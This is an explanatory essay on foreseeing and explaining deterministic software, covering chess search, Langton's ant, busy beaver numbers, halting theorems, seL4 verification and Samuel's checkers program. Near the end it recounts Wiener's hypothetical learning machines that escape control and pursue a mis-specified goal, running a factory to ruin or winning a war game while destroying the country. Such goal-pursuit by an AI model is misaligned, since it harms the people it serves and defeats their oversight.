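# Complex Deterministic Software: Foreseeing, Explaining and Attributing Intentions to What It Does

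## What a deterministic program is and what can be asked about it

A deterministic program is a computer program for which the code, the starting state and the input together allow only one output. A pocket calculator runs one, and so does a chess computer, at least in its simplest form. Determinism is mostly a convenience for engineers, because they can reproduce a fault and track it down. It also interests philosophers, because deterministic programs regularly surprise the people who wrote them. A chess program may beat its author with moves the author cannot explain, and the author will naturally say that it "wanted" the pawn or "saw" the threat. Such programs raise three separate questions that people often confuse: whether anyone can foresee what the program will do, what would count as explaining it afterwards, and whether words like "wanted" are more than a manner of speaking.

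A deterministic program can be written as output = F(code, state, input), where F is a mathematical function that gives exactly one output for each combination of code, state and input. "State" covers everything in the machine's memory when the run begins, including leftovers from earlier runs. Alan Turing (1950) gives a small example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A wheel with three positions clicks round to the next one every second unless a lever holds it still, and a lamp lights in one of the three positions. The wheel's position is the state, the lever is the input and the lamp is the output. Anyone who knows the wheel's current position and the lever's future settings can predict everything the lamp will do. A real computer works the same way but has far more possible states. Turing put the number for the Manchester computer of his day at about 2^165,000.

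Turing also admits that, strictly speaking, there are no such machines. Real wheels move continuously, though it is useful to treat them as if they clicked from one position to the next. In *Determinism*, the computer scientist Edward Lee (2021) argues more generally that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems. Lee calls a model deterministic if the initial state and the inputs define exactly one behaviour, so whether a model is deterministic depends on what counts as an input. Specifying the inputs clears up most of the confusion about seeds and threads.

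### Seeds, threads and rounding

Many deterministic programs shuffle cards or roll dice using a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that computes a long sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed. *Using the seed* (Cafiero 2025) explains that the sequence has the statistical properties that someone using random numbers needs, even though it is computed. Python's documentation, in Debian's *random.rst*, describes the language's standard generator as "completely deterministic" and for that reason rules it out for cryptography. The seed is part of the input, and the same seed gives the same sequence. If the user supplies no seed, the generator takes one from the operating system or the clock, and the program then has an input that nobody wrote down. It is hard to tell from outside whether a program's choices are computed or random. Turing remarks that a machine whose choices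 follow the digits of π would normally look just like one that throws a die.

Repeatability is a more practical matter of whether the program gives the same output when someone runs it again. Stockfish, a free chess program, often does not. It usually runs on several threads, which are streams of instructions that work at the same time and share a memory. The threads finish their pieces of work in a slightly different order each time, so one thread may read what another has just stored, and the calculation takes a different path. *706.stockfish_r*, the benchmarking body SPEC's description of a processor speed test built on Stockfish, warns that users can get a different "best" move from run to run, and that there is no limit to how far the runs can diverge. IBM's Deep Blue, which searched on many processors in parallel, had the same problem. SPEC's remedy was to allow only one thread. Even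 that does not guarantee repeatability if the search has a time limit, since the machine may get through a few more positions in one run than in another.

Rounding is the other cause of variation between runs. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the two 0.4s are added first, the total is 101. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, so the order of the additions can vary, which can change the total. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) study this variation in parallel programs in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. The errors accumulate when a program repeats a calculation many times, and the paper describes deep learning as sometimes extremely sensitive to them.

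The size of the effect is easiest to see in pictures. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six programs that generate an image from a written prompt. They held the prompt and seed fixed and generated each image once alone and once in a batch with other requests. With Emu3.5, none of 100 batched images exactly matched the one generated alone, and many differed in structure. With HiDream-O1, every image matched in two of the three number formats they tried. In every control they report, repeating a run with the same batch on the same hardware produced a bit-for-bit identical image. They think the likely cause is the order of additions, which changes with the shape of the batch.

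Such an image generator is deterministic only if the batch and the graphics processor count as inputs along with the prompt and the seed, and then at least for the configurations that Conde and colleagues reran. To be deterministic, Stockfish on eight threads would need the exact timing of every thread as an input, which in practice nobody can reproduce.

### Fixed is not the same as known

A program's designer may have no idea what it will output, even if everything that affects the program is controlled and only one output is possible. *Determinism and Indeterminism*, an encyclopedia entry on determinism in physics, takes the core of determinism to be "unique evolution", meaning that a given state always has the same sequel, and treats predictability as neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Casinos, for example, can predict their yearly takings well enough even though their wheels may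 be indeterministic.

Before any chess program existed, the American mathematician Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that the designer can calculate the machine's move in any position, and so "in a sense" can play as well as the machine. But the calculation would take far too long. Shannon estimated that a program that examines three moves ahead for each side has to score about a billion positions. A designer who scored one a minute without stopping would need about 1,900 years to predict one move.

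Foresight, then, means knowing something about the output before running the program, and that something can be more or less.

The most demanding kind of prediction is of a program's exact output. For example, a shopper who adds up the prices in the basket before reaching the till knows the total it will print.

Knowledge of a statistical pattern is much weaker. Someone playing a roulette app whose wheel has 18 red, 18 black and 2 green pockets can expect red on about 47% of a long run of spins, but can't predict the next one.

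One can also know a program's final result without knowing the steps that lead to it. An amateur who plays against a phone's chess app at full strength knows that the app will win but could not predict its second move. This knowledge comes from experience. The developers of Stockfish write that the gap between their program and human players is now so large that one can hardly measure it. Such knowledge can also come from explicit rules. Shannon describes a machine built by Torres y Quevedo in 1914 that played king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate however its human opponent moved.

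Finally, a proven limit is something that holds for every run. A shuffled playlist will play each song exactly once before it starts again, and we know this without trying every seed because shuffling only rearranges the list. Such limits can be surprisingly strong. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and in the usual version whoever takes the last match wins. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, the player about to move can force a win exactly when some column contains an odd number of ones. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the rows are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column contains a single one. Taking two matches from the first pile is a winning move because it leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every column contains an even number of ones. Engineers built a machine that used this rule, and Westinghouse exhibited it at the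 New York World's Fair. Without predicting how any particular game would go, they could prove that the machine would never lose from a winning position.

### How a chess program arrives at a move

No one has found such a rule for chess. In principle, a machine could play out every continuation to the end and work backwards. But Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 continuations from the opening position, and that a machine examining one every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

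The search tree consists of the moves available now, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side already leads to around a thousand positions. An evaluation function gives each position at the tips of the tree a number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. Shannon's example counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. He describes the half and the tenth as his own rough estimates.

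What remains is to get from the numbers at the tips to a move, and the usual method is minimax. Black will presumably reply so as to make the score as low as possible, so White should take the move whose worst outcome is best. If P(i, j) is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j, and f is the evaluation function, White plays the move i that gives

max over i of ( min over j of f(P(i, j)) ).

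When programmers say that a program "chooses" a move, this comparison of numbers is what they are describing.

In this example, the two sides in a chess game have equal material. White can either capture a pawn (move A) or use the queen to capture Black's queen (move B). Black has only two replies to each move, which keeps the tree small, and only material counts.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score after the reply | Score after White's best next move |
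|---|---|---|---|
| A: take a pawn | Guard everything | +1 | +1 |
| A: take a pawn | Leave a knight undefended | +1 | +4 |
| B: take the queen | Take White's queen back | 0 | +5 |
| B: take the queen | Do something else | +9 | +9 |

If the search stops after Black's reply, White's worst outcome is +1 after A and 0 after B, so the program plays A. If the search runs one step further, White gets another turn and the rule becomes max, min, max. After B, the black piece that takes back the queen leaves a rook unguarded, and White can capture it. This raises the worst case after B to +5, while the worst case after A stays at +1, so the program plays B. The two searches differ only in depth and use the same position, piece values and rule for comparing them.

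A search that stopped after White's own move would also have picked B, but only because it would have scored B at +9, missing that Black takes the queen back on the next move. A fourth step might overturn the choice of B again, if the rook turned out to be bait. Shannon used the exchange of queens to argue that a program should follow captures and checks until the position is quiet, and only then score it.

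Modern programs do something similar, and they also prune, which means cutting off branches that look poor to search the others more deeply. Stockfish's developers say it discards more than 90% of the moves. It plays far better chess than a full search would, but pruning removes the guarantee of finding every checkmate within a given depth. A full search to nine half-moves (single moves by one side) cannot miss a checkmate in five, whereas Stockfish misses some short mates until its nominal depth is much higher.

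A person wrote down Shannon's 9, 5 and 3 and could give reasons for them. A trained neural network replaces such a formula with a calculation containing thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. The designer writes the layout of the calculation and the training procedure, which uses many examples to adjust the numbers little by little so that the network's answers become less wrong. Nobody needs to have a reason for any particular number. In game programs, a value network estimates who is likely to win and a policy network estimates which moves are promising. Once training stops, the numbers stay fixed and the network is as deterministic as any formula. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page, the developers deleted their hand-written evaluation in August 2023, which was about 250 rating points weaker than the network that replaced it. With a gap of that size, the stronger side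 can expect to score roughly four points out of five. The tree search uses the network's scores in much the same way as it used the old ones. Turing had wanted his definition of a machine to include one that works although its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they developed it largely by experiment.

### Foresight, explanation and intention

For any program, we can ask which of the four kinds of foresight its designers had, and whether they could have had more without running it.

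People ask for an explanation when a program's output surprises them. In principle, we can always explain a deterministic program's output by running it again and keeping a trace, the record of every step. This assumes that the program is repeatable, since otherwise the second run may not reproduce the surprise. The trace for the small tree above is four lines long and anyone can follow it, but a trace for a billion positions, though equally correct, is too long for anyone to read. Also, people who ask why the program gave up its queen usually want something other than a complete record. They may want a reason in chess terms, the faulty line of code, or the smallest change that would have led to a different move, and a good answer to one of these may not help with the others.

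Intention attribution is the practice of saying that a program wants, plans or believes something. It covers at least three different claims. "It is trying to win the rook" credits the program with an intention, an aim that its moves serve. "It thinks the rook is undefended" credits it with a belief, which can be true or false. "It understands pins" credits it with a grasp of what a pin is. A person can easily have one of these without another. Someone can believe it will rain without intending anything about it, and a pupil can believe E = mc² on a teacher's word without understanding it.

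Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean that a state is about something, so a belief about a rook has intentionality even if it leads to no action. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a chess computer's moves by treating it as a rational player with beliefs and desires. He spells the word with a capital I to distinguish it from intending to do something. He also distinguishes believing information from merely storing it. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English possesses its information in a sense, but not in the way a chess computer must possess the information it uses to choose a move.

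Whether people can foresee what a program will do does not settle whether they should attribute intentions to it. No one can guess the next number from a pseudo-random generator without the seed, but no one would say that the generator wants anything. Torres y Quevedo's chess endgame machine followed explicit rules that he could have recited, yet most people would describe it as "trying to corner the king".

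## Small programs whose behaviour has to be found by running them

Some very small programs are as hard to predict as a chess program that examines a great many positions. In 1950 Turing described a program he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried. He was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because no one can write down complete laws of their behaviour. The program followed laws, yet he doubted that an observer could find them in a thousand years.

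His challenge was to someone who sees only the replies. Anyone with the code could work out the next reply by hand, however slowly. This leaves open whether someone who knows the rules can predict the result without carrying them out. Langton's ant is a good test because its rules can be stated in two sentences.

### Langton's ant

The American computer scientist Christopher Langton introduced the ant in 1986. It stands on an endless grid of squares, all white at first. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then switches the square's colour and moves forward one square. Its first four moves take it in a loop back to its starting square, which is now black, so it turns left and moves to a square it has not visited.

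The trail of Langton's ant is symmetrical for about 500 steps, according to Etse (2026) in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* The trail then becomes disordered until around step 10,000, when the ant suddenly starts to repeat a cycle of 104 steps. Each cycle moves the ant two squares along a diagonal, and it continues in that direction for ever, building a path called the highway. *Dynamics of Langton's ant allowed to periodically go straight* (2018) puts the start of the highway at step 9,977.

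On a blank grid the highway is certain to continue, because the ant has only white squares ahead and must repeat the same 104 steps. It is not known whether the ant always ends up on a highway if some squares are black at the start. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao (2024), in *Ants on the highway*, filled an 11-by-11 patch at random, ran the ant for 100,000 steps, and did this at least 100 million times. Every run ended in the 104-step highway. They are still cautious because of their results with related ants that use more colours. A four-colour ant reached a highway in about 23% of runs, nearly always one with a 384-step cycle, but about three in a million of its highways had a different cycle length. A smaller experiment would probably have missed these, and the original ant may have rare endings too.

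People have proved, without running the ant, that it never stays inside a finite region. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so its moves are alternately horizontal and vertical. If we colour the grid like a chessboard (ignoring the ant's own black and white), it always enters squares of one colour horizontally and squares of the other vertically. Suppose it did stay in a finite region. The region has only finitely many arrangements, and the rules also run backwards without ambiguity, so the ant would have to repeat one fixed cycle for ever, visiting each square on it again and again. Take the top visited square in the rightmost column of visited squares. The ant never visits the squares above it and to its right, so it can only enter and leave by the left and the bottom. If it enters from the left, it must leave by the bottom, which is always a right turn. But the square changes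 colour at each visit, so on the next visit the ant must turn left, which takes it out of the region. If it enters from the bottom, the same argument works with left and right turns exchanged.

So a person who knows the rules can prove a limit on where the ant goes and, once it has passed step 9,977, can calculate its position at any later time. No one has found a better way to work out its path during the disordered part than to follow it step by step.

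### The fifth busy beaver number

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of 0s and 1s, a head that reads one square at a time, and a table of instructions. For each of the machine's internal states and each symbol it may read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with n states can run, starting from a tape of 0s, before it stops. Machines that never stop don't count. The largest possible number of steps is S(n), one of the "busy beaver" numbers. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, prove that the fifth is 47,176,870. This is the whole program that runs for that long:

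| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, state A |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989, and a modern computer can easily run it to the end. The hard part was to show that every other five-state machine either stops no later than this one or never stops. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. An online group, mostly people without academic posts, completed the proof in spring 2024 using Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

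There are nearly 17 trillion possible five-state tables. The group cut this to 181,385,789 by leaving entries blank until a machine reached them and by ignoring tables that differ only in the names of the states. Running a machine can show that it stops, but not that it never will, since it might always stop at the next step. To prove that it never stops, one has to find a set of situations that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never stops. The group wrote programs that search for such sets, and these dealt with almost all the machines that run for ever. Thirteen needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. No computer could get that far one step at a time, so people know what this machine eventually does from a proof rather than from running it to that point.

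The group has found six-state machines that it expects to remain unsolved. One of these, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and applies a rule repeatedly. If the number is even, it multiplies it by 3/2. If the number is odd, it multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine stops only if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A rough calculation puts the chance of this at less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but no one can prove that it won't happen.

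### Why no single method works for every program

The group needed many programs and thirteen separate proofs because no single program can determine, for every program, whether it stops. This is the halting theorem, which goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s and is proved by contradiction.

Suppose a program H takes the text of any program and any input, and always determines correctly whether that program stops on that input. We can then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops for ever if H outputs "it stops", and stops if H outputs "it runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong and no such program can exist.

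It follows that no program can calculate S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any n-state machine stops on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this from stopping to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property. An example is the property of printing 7 for some input. To find out whether a program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P without showing its output and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 exactly if P stops, so a perfect detector of 7-printing programs would also solve the halting problem. The theorem does not cover properties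 of a program's text, such as being under 100 lines long, which anyone can check by counting the lines.

These theorems rule out only a method that works for all programs, though people sometimes cite them as proof that no one can know what a complex program will do. For each proposed H, the proof constructs one program on which H fails, but this doesn't show that any other particular program is unpredictable. People were able to determine whether each of the 181 million machines in the busy beaver proof halts.

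Blanchard and colleagues describe a harder case, a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs for ever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel they cannot be used to prove that it does, although a stronger set of axioms can.

The theorems also apply only to programs that may run without limit. If a program must stop within ten seconds or a million steps, one can learn its output by running it. Most game programs are like this. Limited space can have the same effect, as it does for Langton's ant. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles arranged black and white squares so that the ant's path carries out logical operations, and with an infinite starting pattern it can compute anything a computer can. Some questions about the ant therefore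 can't be answered by any general method. On a finite board they can be, because the ant must leave after a limited number of steps. Etse proves that it leaves an n-by-n board within (n+1)! steps, whatever the starting colours. For a 9-by-9 board this is 3,628,800 steps, which a laptop can easily run.

### Shortcuts and coarse descriptions

Running a program to learn its output isn't foresight, so for programs that always stop, the more useful question is whether someone can find the output with less work than the program does. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no such shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that the only way to know the state of such a system after a million steps is to work through a million steps. The ant on its highway is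 reducible, because one division by 104 replaces stepping through any number of cycles.

Wolfram studied cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update together by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. This allows 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Wolfram conjectured from experiments that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can replace running them. This is hard to prove, and Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110.

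The philosopher Mark Bedau uses a similar idea to define emergence, the appearance of large-scale patterns that seem independent of the small-scale rules producing them. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions, "but only by simulation". One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. A certain group of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off smaller groups that travel away. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except to run it. When run, it settles down after 1,103 steps.

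Bedau argues that weak emergence does not depend on human ignorance, because even an unlimited calculator would have to simulate the system, though it would do so faster. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that critics such as Wilson object that a definition based on what one can derive is about knowledge, not the world. Bedau seems able to answer this in principle, because the existence of a shorter derivation is a mathematical fact regardless of what anyone knows. In practice it is much harder to say which systems qualify. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) calls it impossible today to predict the ant's long-term path from its rules without simulating it. This is good evidence that no one has a shortcut, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

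Israeli and Goldenfeld object that people rarely want to know every cell, and that a system with no shortcut for predicting its details may have one for its broad features. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that correctly gives the blocks' later values. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random, but if we group the cells in threes and count a block as 1 only if all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if all three cells it depends on are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Checking the cases shows that three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row, so every solid run of 1s loses a cell at each end per step, and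 no new run of three ever forms. We can therefore predict that a run of 101 cells will shrink to a single cell after 50 steps, without calculating the disorder around it.

But nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it may have a shortcut for the details as well. They do count rule 110 as proven irreducible, but the prediction they found for it, that the sequence 01010 never appears after the start, has almost no content. They also construct an irreducible automaton with a useful coarse description by running rules 110 and 128 side by side and then ignoring rule 110. This shows that irreducible systems can be partly predictable, though the example is rather artificial. They could not simplify rule 30 at all, and they don't know whether a larger search would have succeeded.

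### Proving a limit for a real program

Often the people who depend on a program mainly need to know what it will never do. Formal verification means proving such things mathematically about the program's code. A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do with the memory and the processor. A single mistake in it can damage anything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues prove that the microkernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The proof covers all of the roughly 8,700 lines except the 1,200 that start the microkernel up.

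The proof relates three versions of the kernel. The first is an abstract specification, which lists the permitted results of each operation. For example, when the kernel has to decide which task runs next, this specification allows any task that is ready. The second is a more detailed specification that fixes how the kernel chooses, which is by priority, with tasks of equal priority taking turns. The third is the C code. The proof shows that every step of the C code matches a step that the second version allows, and that every step of the second matches one that the first allows. Anything proved about all behaviour permitted by the abstract specification therefore holds for the code too. The proof also assumes that the programs running on top of the kernel could do anything to the memory open to them, so it covers faulty and malicious programs.

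The kernel therefore never crashes, and every request to it eventually gets a reply. Klein and colleagues write that they can "predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation", but this is true only as far as the specification goes. The abstract specification doesn't determine which task runs next, and working that out from the code would require knowing what every program and device is about to do. Their proof sets limits on the kernel's behaviour that hold whichever task runs.

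None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem, because the kernel's developers needed a proof for only one program and designed that program to make the proof easier. For example, they limited it to a single processor and blocked interruptions during most operations. Even so, the proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about two and a half to design and write the kernel. The final stage of the proof alone uncovered 160 bugs, only 16 of which testing and other checks had found.

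According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof holds only if the hardware works as described, a few hundred lines of hand-written machine instructions are correct, and no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Klein and colleagues also had to trust the compiler, the program that turns C into machine instructions, but for some processors an automatic tool now checks its output. A separate proof that secrets don't leak between programs doesn't cover leaks through timing. By the seL4 project's own count, the verified code has had no functional correctness failures since 2009, while every kind of unverified code around it has had small defects. This is what one would expect if the proof is sound and the remaining risk lies in the assumptions.

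The specification can also fail to describe what its writers wanted, and the project still runs tests to check this. It would be easy to specify that a chess program makes only legal moves and always answers in time, and people could prove both. It would be just as easy to specify that the program never turns a won position into a lost one, but proving this would require knowing which positions are won, and no one knows that for chess as a whole.

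## Samuel's checkers program and the claim that a machine only does what it is told

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." People still quote this as proof that a computer only does what its programmer tells it to do. In one sense that is plainly true, but someone still had to run the five-state busy beaver machine to find out when it stops, even though it follows its table of instructions exactly.

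In 1950, Turing discussed Lovelace's remark as one of several objections to the idea of a thinking machine. He restated it as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines frequently surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what to expect. He expected a critic to credit him, not the machine, for these surprises, and answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a machine, a book or another person.

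The more important part of his reply was that the objection falsely assumes that anyone who grasps a fact at once grasps everything that follows from it. If this were true, nobody would learn anything by working out the consequences of what they already knew. In a radio talk the next year, he went further and was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if its program led it to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated. He expected this mainly of machines that learn, whose teachers would often have little idea of what was going on inside them.

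### How Samuel's program learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had such a machine playing checkers by 1955. In 1959 he reported that eight to ten hours of play are enough for a computer to learn to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The basic program uses a tree search and minimax, much like Shannon's design for chess. It normally looks at least three single moves ahead, and up to twenty if there are captures to follow up. Samuel added two kinds of learning and tested them separately.

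In rote learning, the program stores positions from its games on magnetic tape, together with the scores its searches gave them. Suppose every search goes three moves deep. If a later search reaches a stored position at the end of its three moves, the stored score already takes account of three more, so the program has in effect looked six moves ahead. The program stores the new score too, and a later search can build on it in the same way.

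This caused an unexpected problem. Two kings nearly always beat one, so once the tape held enough of these endings, every move led to a position with a winning score, and the scores did not favour moves that made progress. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing the size of a score for each move between a position and the result, so that a quick win scored better than a slow one and a slow loss better than a quick one. This one adjustment produces what a spectator would describe as pressing for the win when ahead and playing for time when behind.

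With about 53,000 positions on tape, the program played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance. Its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least twenty times as many positions. He rated the program a better-than-average novice.

His other method, learning by generalisation, stores no positions and changes the evaluation function instead. The score of a position is its piece advantage plus a weighted sum of sixteen features:

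c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₆x₁₆

Each x compares the two sides on one feature, such as the number of kings in the centre or the number of men with empty squares all round them, and each c is the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which 22 were in reserve at any time. The piece advantage was not one of the 38, and the program could not alter it.

To find good weights, Samuel had one version of the program, Alpha, play against another, Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its own after each move. Alpha compared the score it had given the position at its previous turn with the score that a search gave the current one. If the new score was higher, the earlier one was presumably too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it.

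For each feature, the program keeps a number C between −1 and +1, which measures how well the feature's contributions have agreed with these changes in the score. The update is

C(new) = C(old) + (s − C(old)) / N

where s is +1 if the contribution and the change had the same sign and −1 if they had opposite signs. N starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256 as the feature is used more, so that a single move matters less and less. If C is 0.40 and N is 16, an agreement raises C to about 0.44 and a disagreement lowers it to about 0.31. The feature with the largest C gets the largest weight, and the program sets the other weights in relation to it. If C becomes negative, the weight changes sign.

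The program's later scores can be used to correct its earlier ones because they come from a search that has looked further into the game, and because the piece advantage ties all the scores to something that matters in checkers. Samuel points out that without this fixed term, the program might settle on features that have nothing to do with good play. It could count the squares on the board, for example, and its scores would then agree perfectly.

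The program also changed which features it used. After each move, it put a mark against the feature with the lowest C. A feature with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of the list replaced it. If Alpha won a game, Beta took over its weights. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, because a large change might move it away from a set of weights that had stopped improving.

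### How well it played

In the first 28 games, at least twenty different features held the top weight at some point. Samuel found that the learning worked and was surprisingly fast, but erratic. One reason was that when the opponent blundered, Alpha's score went up, and the rule credited whatever features its earlier position happened to have. Samuel made the program respond less to rising scores than to falling ones, and slowed the replacement of features from about one every eight moves to one every 32. In the first 28 games of a new series, Alpha won eighteen, lost four and drew six. Samuel warns that the two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during part of the second.

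After about fourteen games of this series, the program had reversed the signs of many features because the starting signs were wrong. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the program gave the largest weight to a yes-or-no combination of two other features, one measuring freedom of movement and the other control of the centre. Samuel had put this combination on the list but had not chosen to rank it first.

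The program now played the middle game well but was weak in the opening. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner. The rote-learning version, by contrast, could usually win an ending once it had a winning position.

In 1962 a later version won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut, and the press reported that a computer had beaten a master. People who later wrote stronger checkers programs doubted this. Nealey was not a master, and one game is very little evidence. The program won none of the six games in a rematch the following year. In 1966 it lost all eight games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then playing for the world championship. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program had become much stronger but still could not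 outplay masters.

Samuel was harsher in a draft epilogue from about 1980, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The second paper had replaced the weighted sum with a system of tables, which he had expected to be far better after more learning. Instead, players who were not masters found its basic limitations and steered it into positions it handled very badly. He also thought it a serious omission that the program was given the experts' moves but never their reasons.

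So the program probably did outplay Samuel, though it never came close to the best players. Outplaying him is enough for the argument about whether it only did what he told it to do.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener used checkers programs as his main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article in *Science*. He rejected the view that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. He wrote that learning programs could beat their programmers and showed originality both in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. In his view, they had therefore escaped their makers' "completely effective control".

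Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand every part of a machine's behaviour sooner or later, but he worried that they might understand it too late, because the machine works so much faster than they do. In one of his examples, a computer runs a factory for maximum output, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight wars from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

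Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In an extract reprinted by Today in Science History (*Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*), he insists that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from those by the programmer's rules. He says that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human actions are as mechanical as the machine's. This view was common. Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers in *Will the Computer Outwit Man* that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program.

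That statement is correct for any deterministic program, almost by definition. Samuel's code, the starting weights and the opponents' moves together implied that the combination of movement and centre control would have the largest weight after 42 games. But Samuel did not foresee it. If he had known which weights to use, he could have typed them in instead of writing a program to find them. Instructions can logically imply an output that their author did not foresee when writing them, because people don't know everything that their own statements imply. For example, a person can know the rules of arithmetic and not know whether 1,000,003 is prime.

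Lovelace's sentence is still true of Samuel's program, at least if we read it literally. Samuel knew how to order the machine to look for better weights, and it did so, even though he did not know how to order it to play better than he did. He had to supply the features himself, because he found no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own.

"What people put in" also includes more than the programmer's instructions. When the program played visitors, its weights depended partly on their moves, which Samuel did not choose.

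I find Samuel's claim about intentions harder to accept.

Samuel's claim holds for the main aim. He fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand, and he notes that with the opposite sign the program would play give-away checkers, where the object is to lose one's pieces, and would learn only to get better at that. The claim does not hold for the subsidiary aims. If a general orders a lieutenant to take a hill and the lieutenant goes through a marsh, the route serves the general's purpose, but the general did not intend that route. Similarly, Samuel intended the program to win but did not intend a sacrifice on the twentieth move that he had never thought of. It doesn't follow that the program intended the sacrifice, and perhaps nobody did, just as nobody intends the path of Langton's ant.

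Samuel's argument that his opponents must believe either in magic or that people are mechanical also has little force against someone like Turing, who saw no great difficulty in the idea that human behaviour follows laws.

Samuel's own figures support Wiener's point about speed. The program took about 30 seconds per move and 7.5 milliseconds to score a position, so it could score up to 4,000 positions per move. A person who scored one a minute would need nearly three days to check a single move. But a person could lose to the program at checkers and still control it, so "escaped" is too strong a word for what happened. The program regularly printed its leading features and their C values, and Samuel could stop it, see that the learning was unstable and change the rules.

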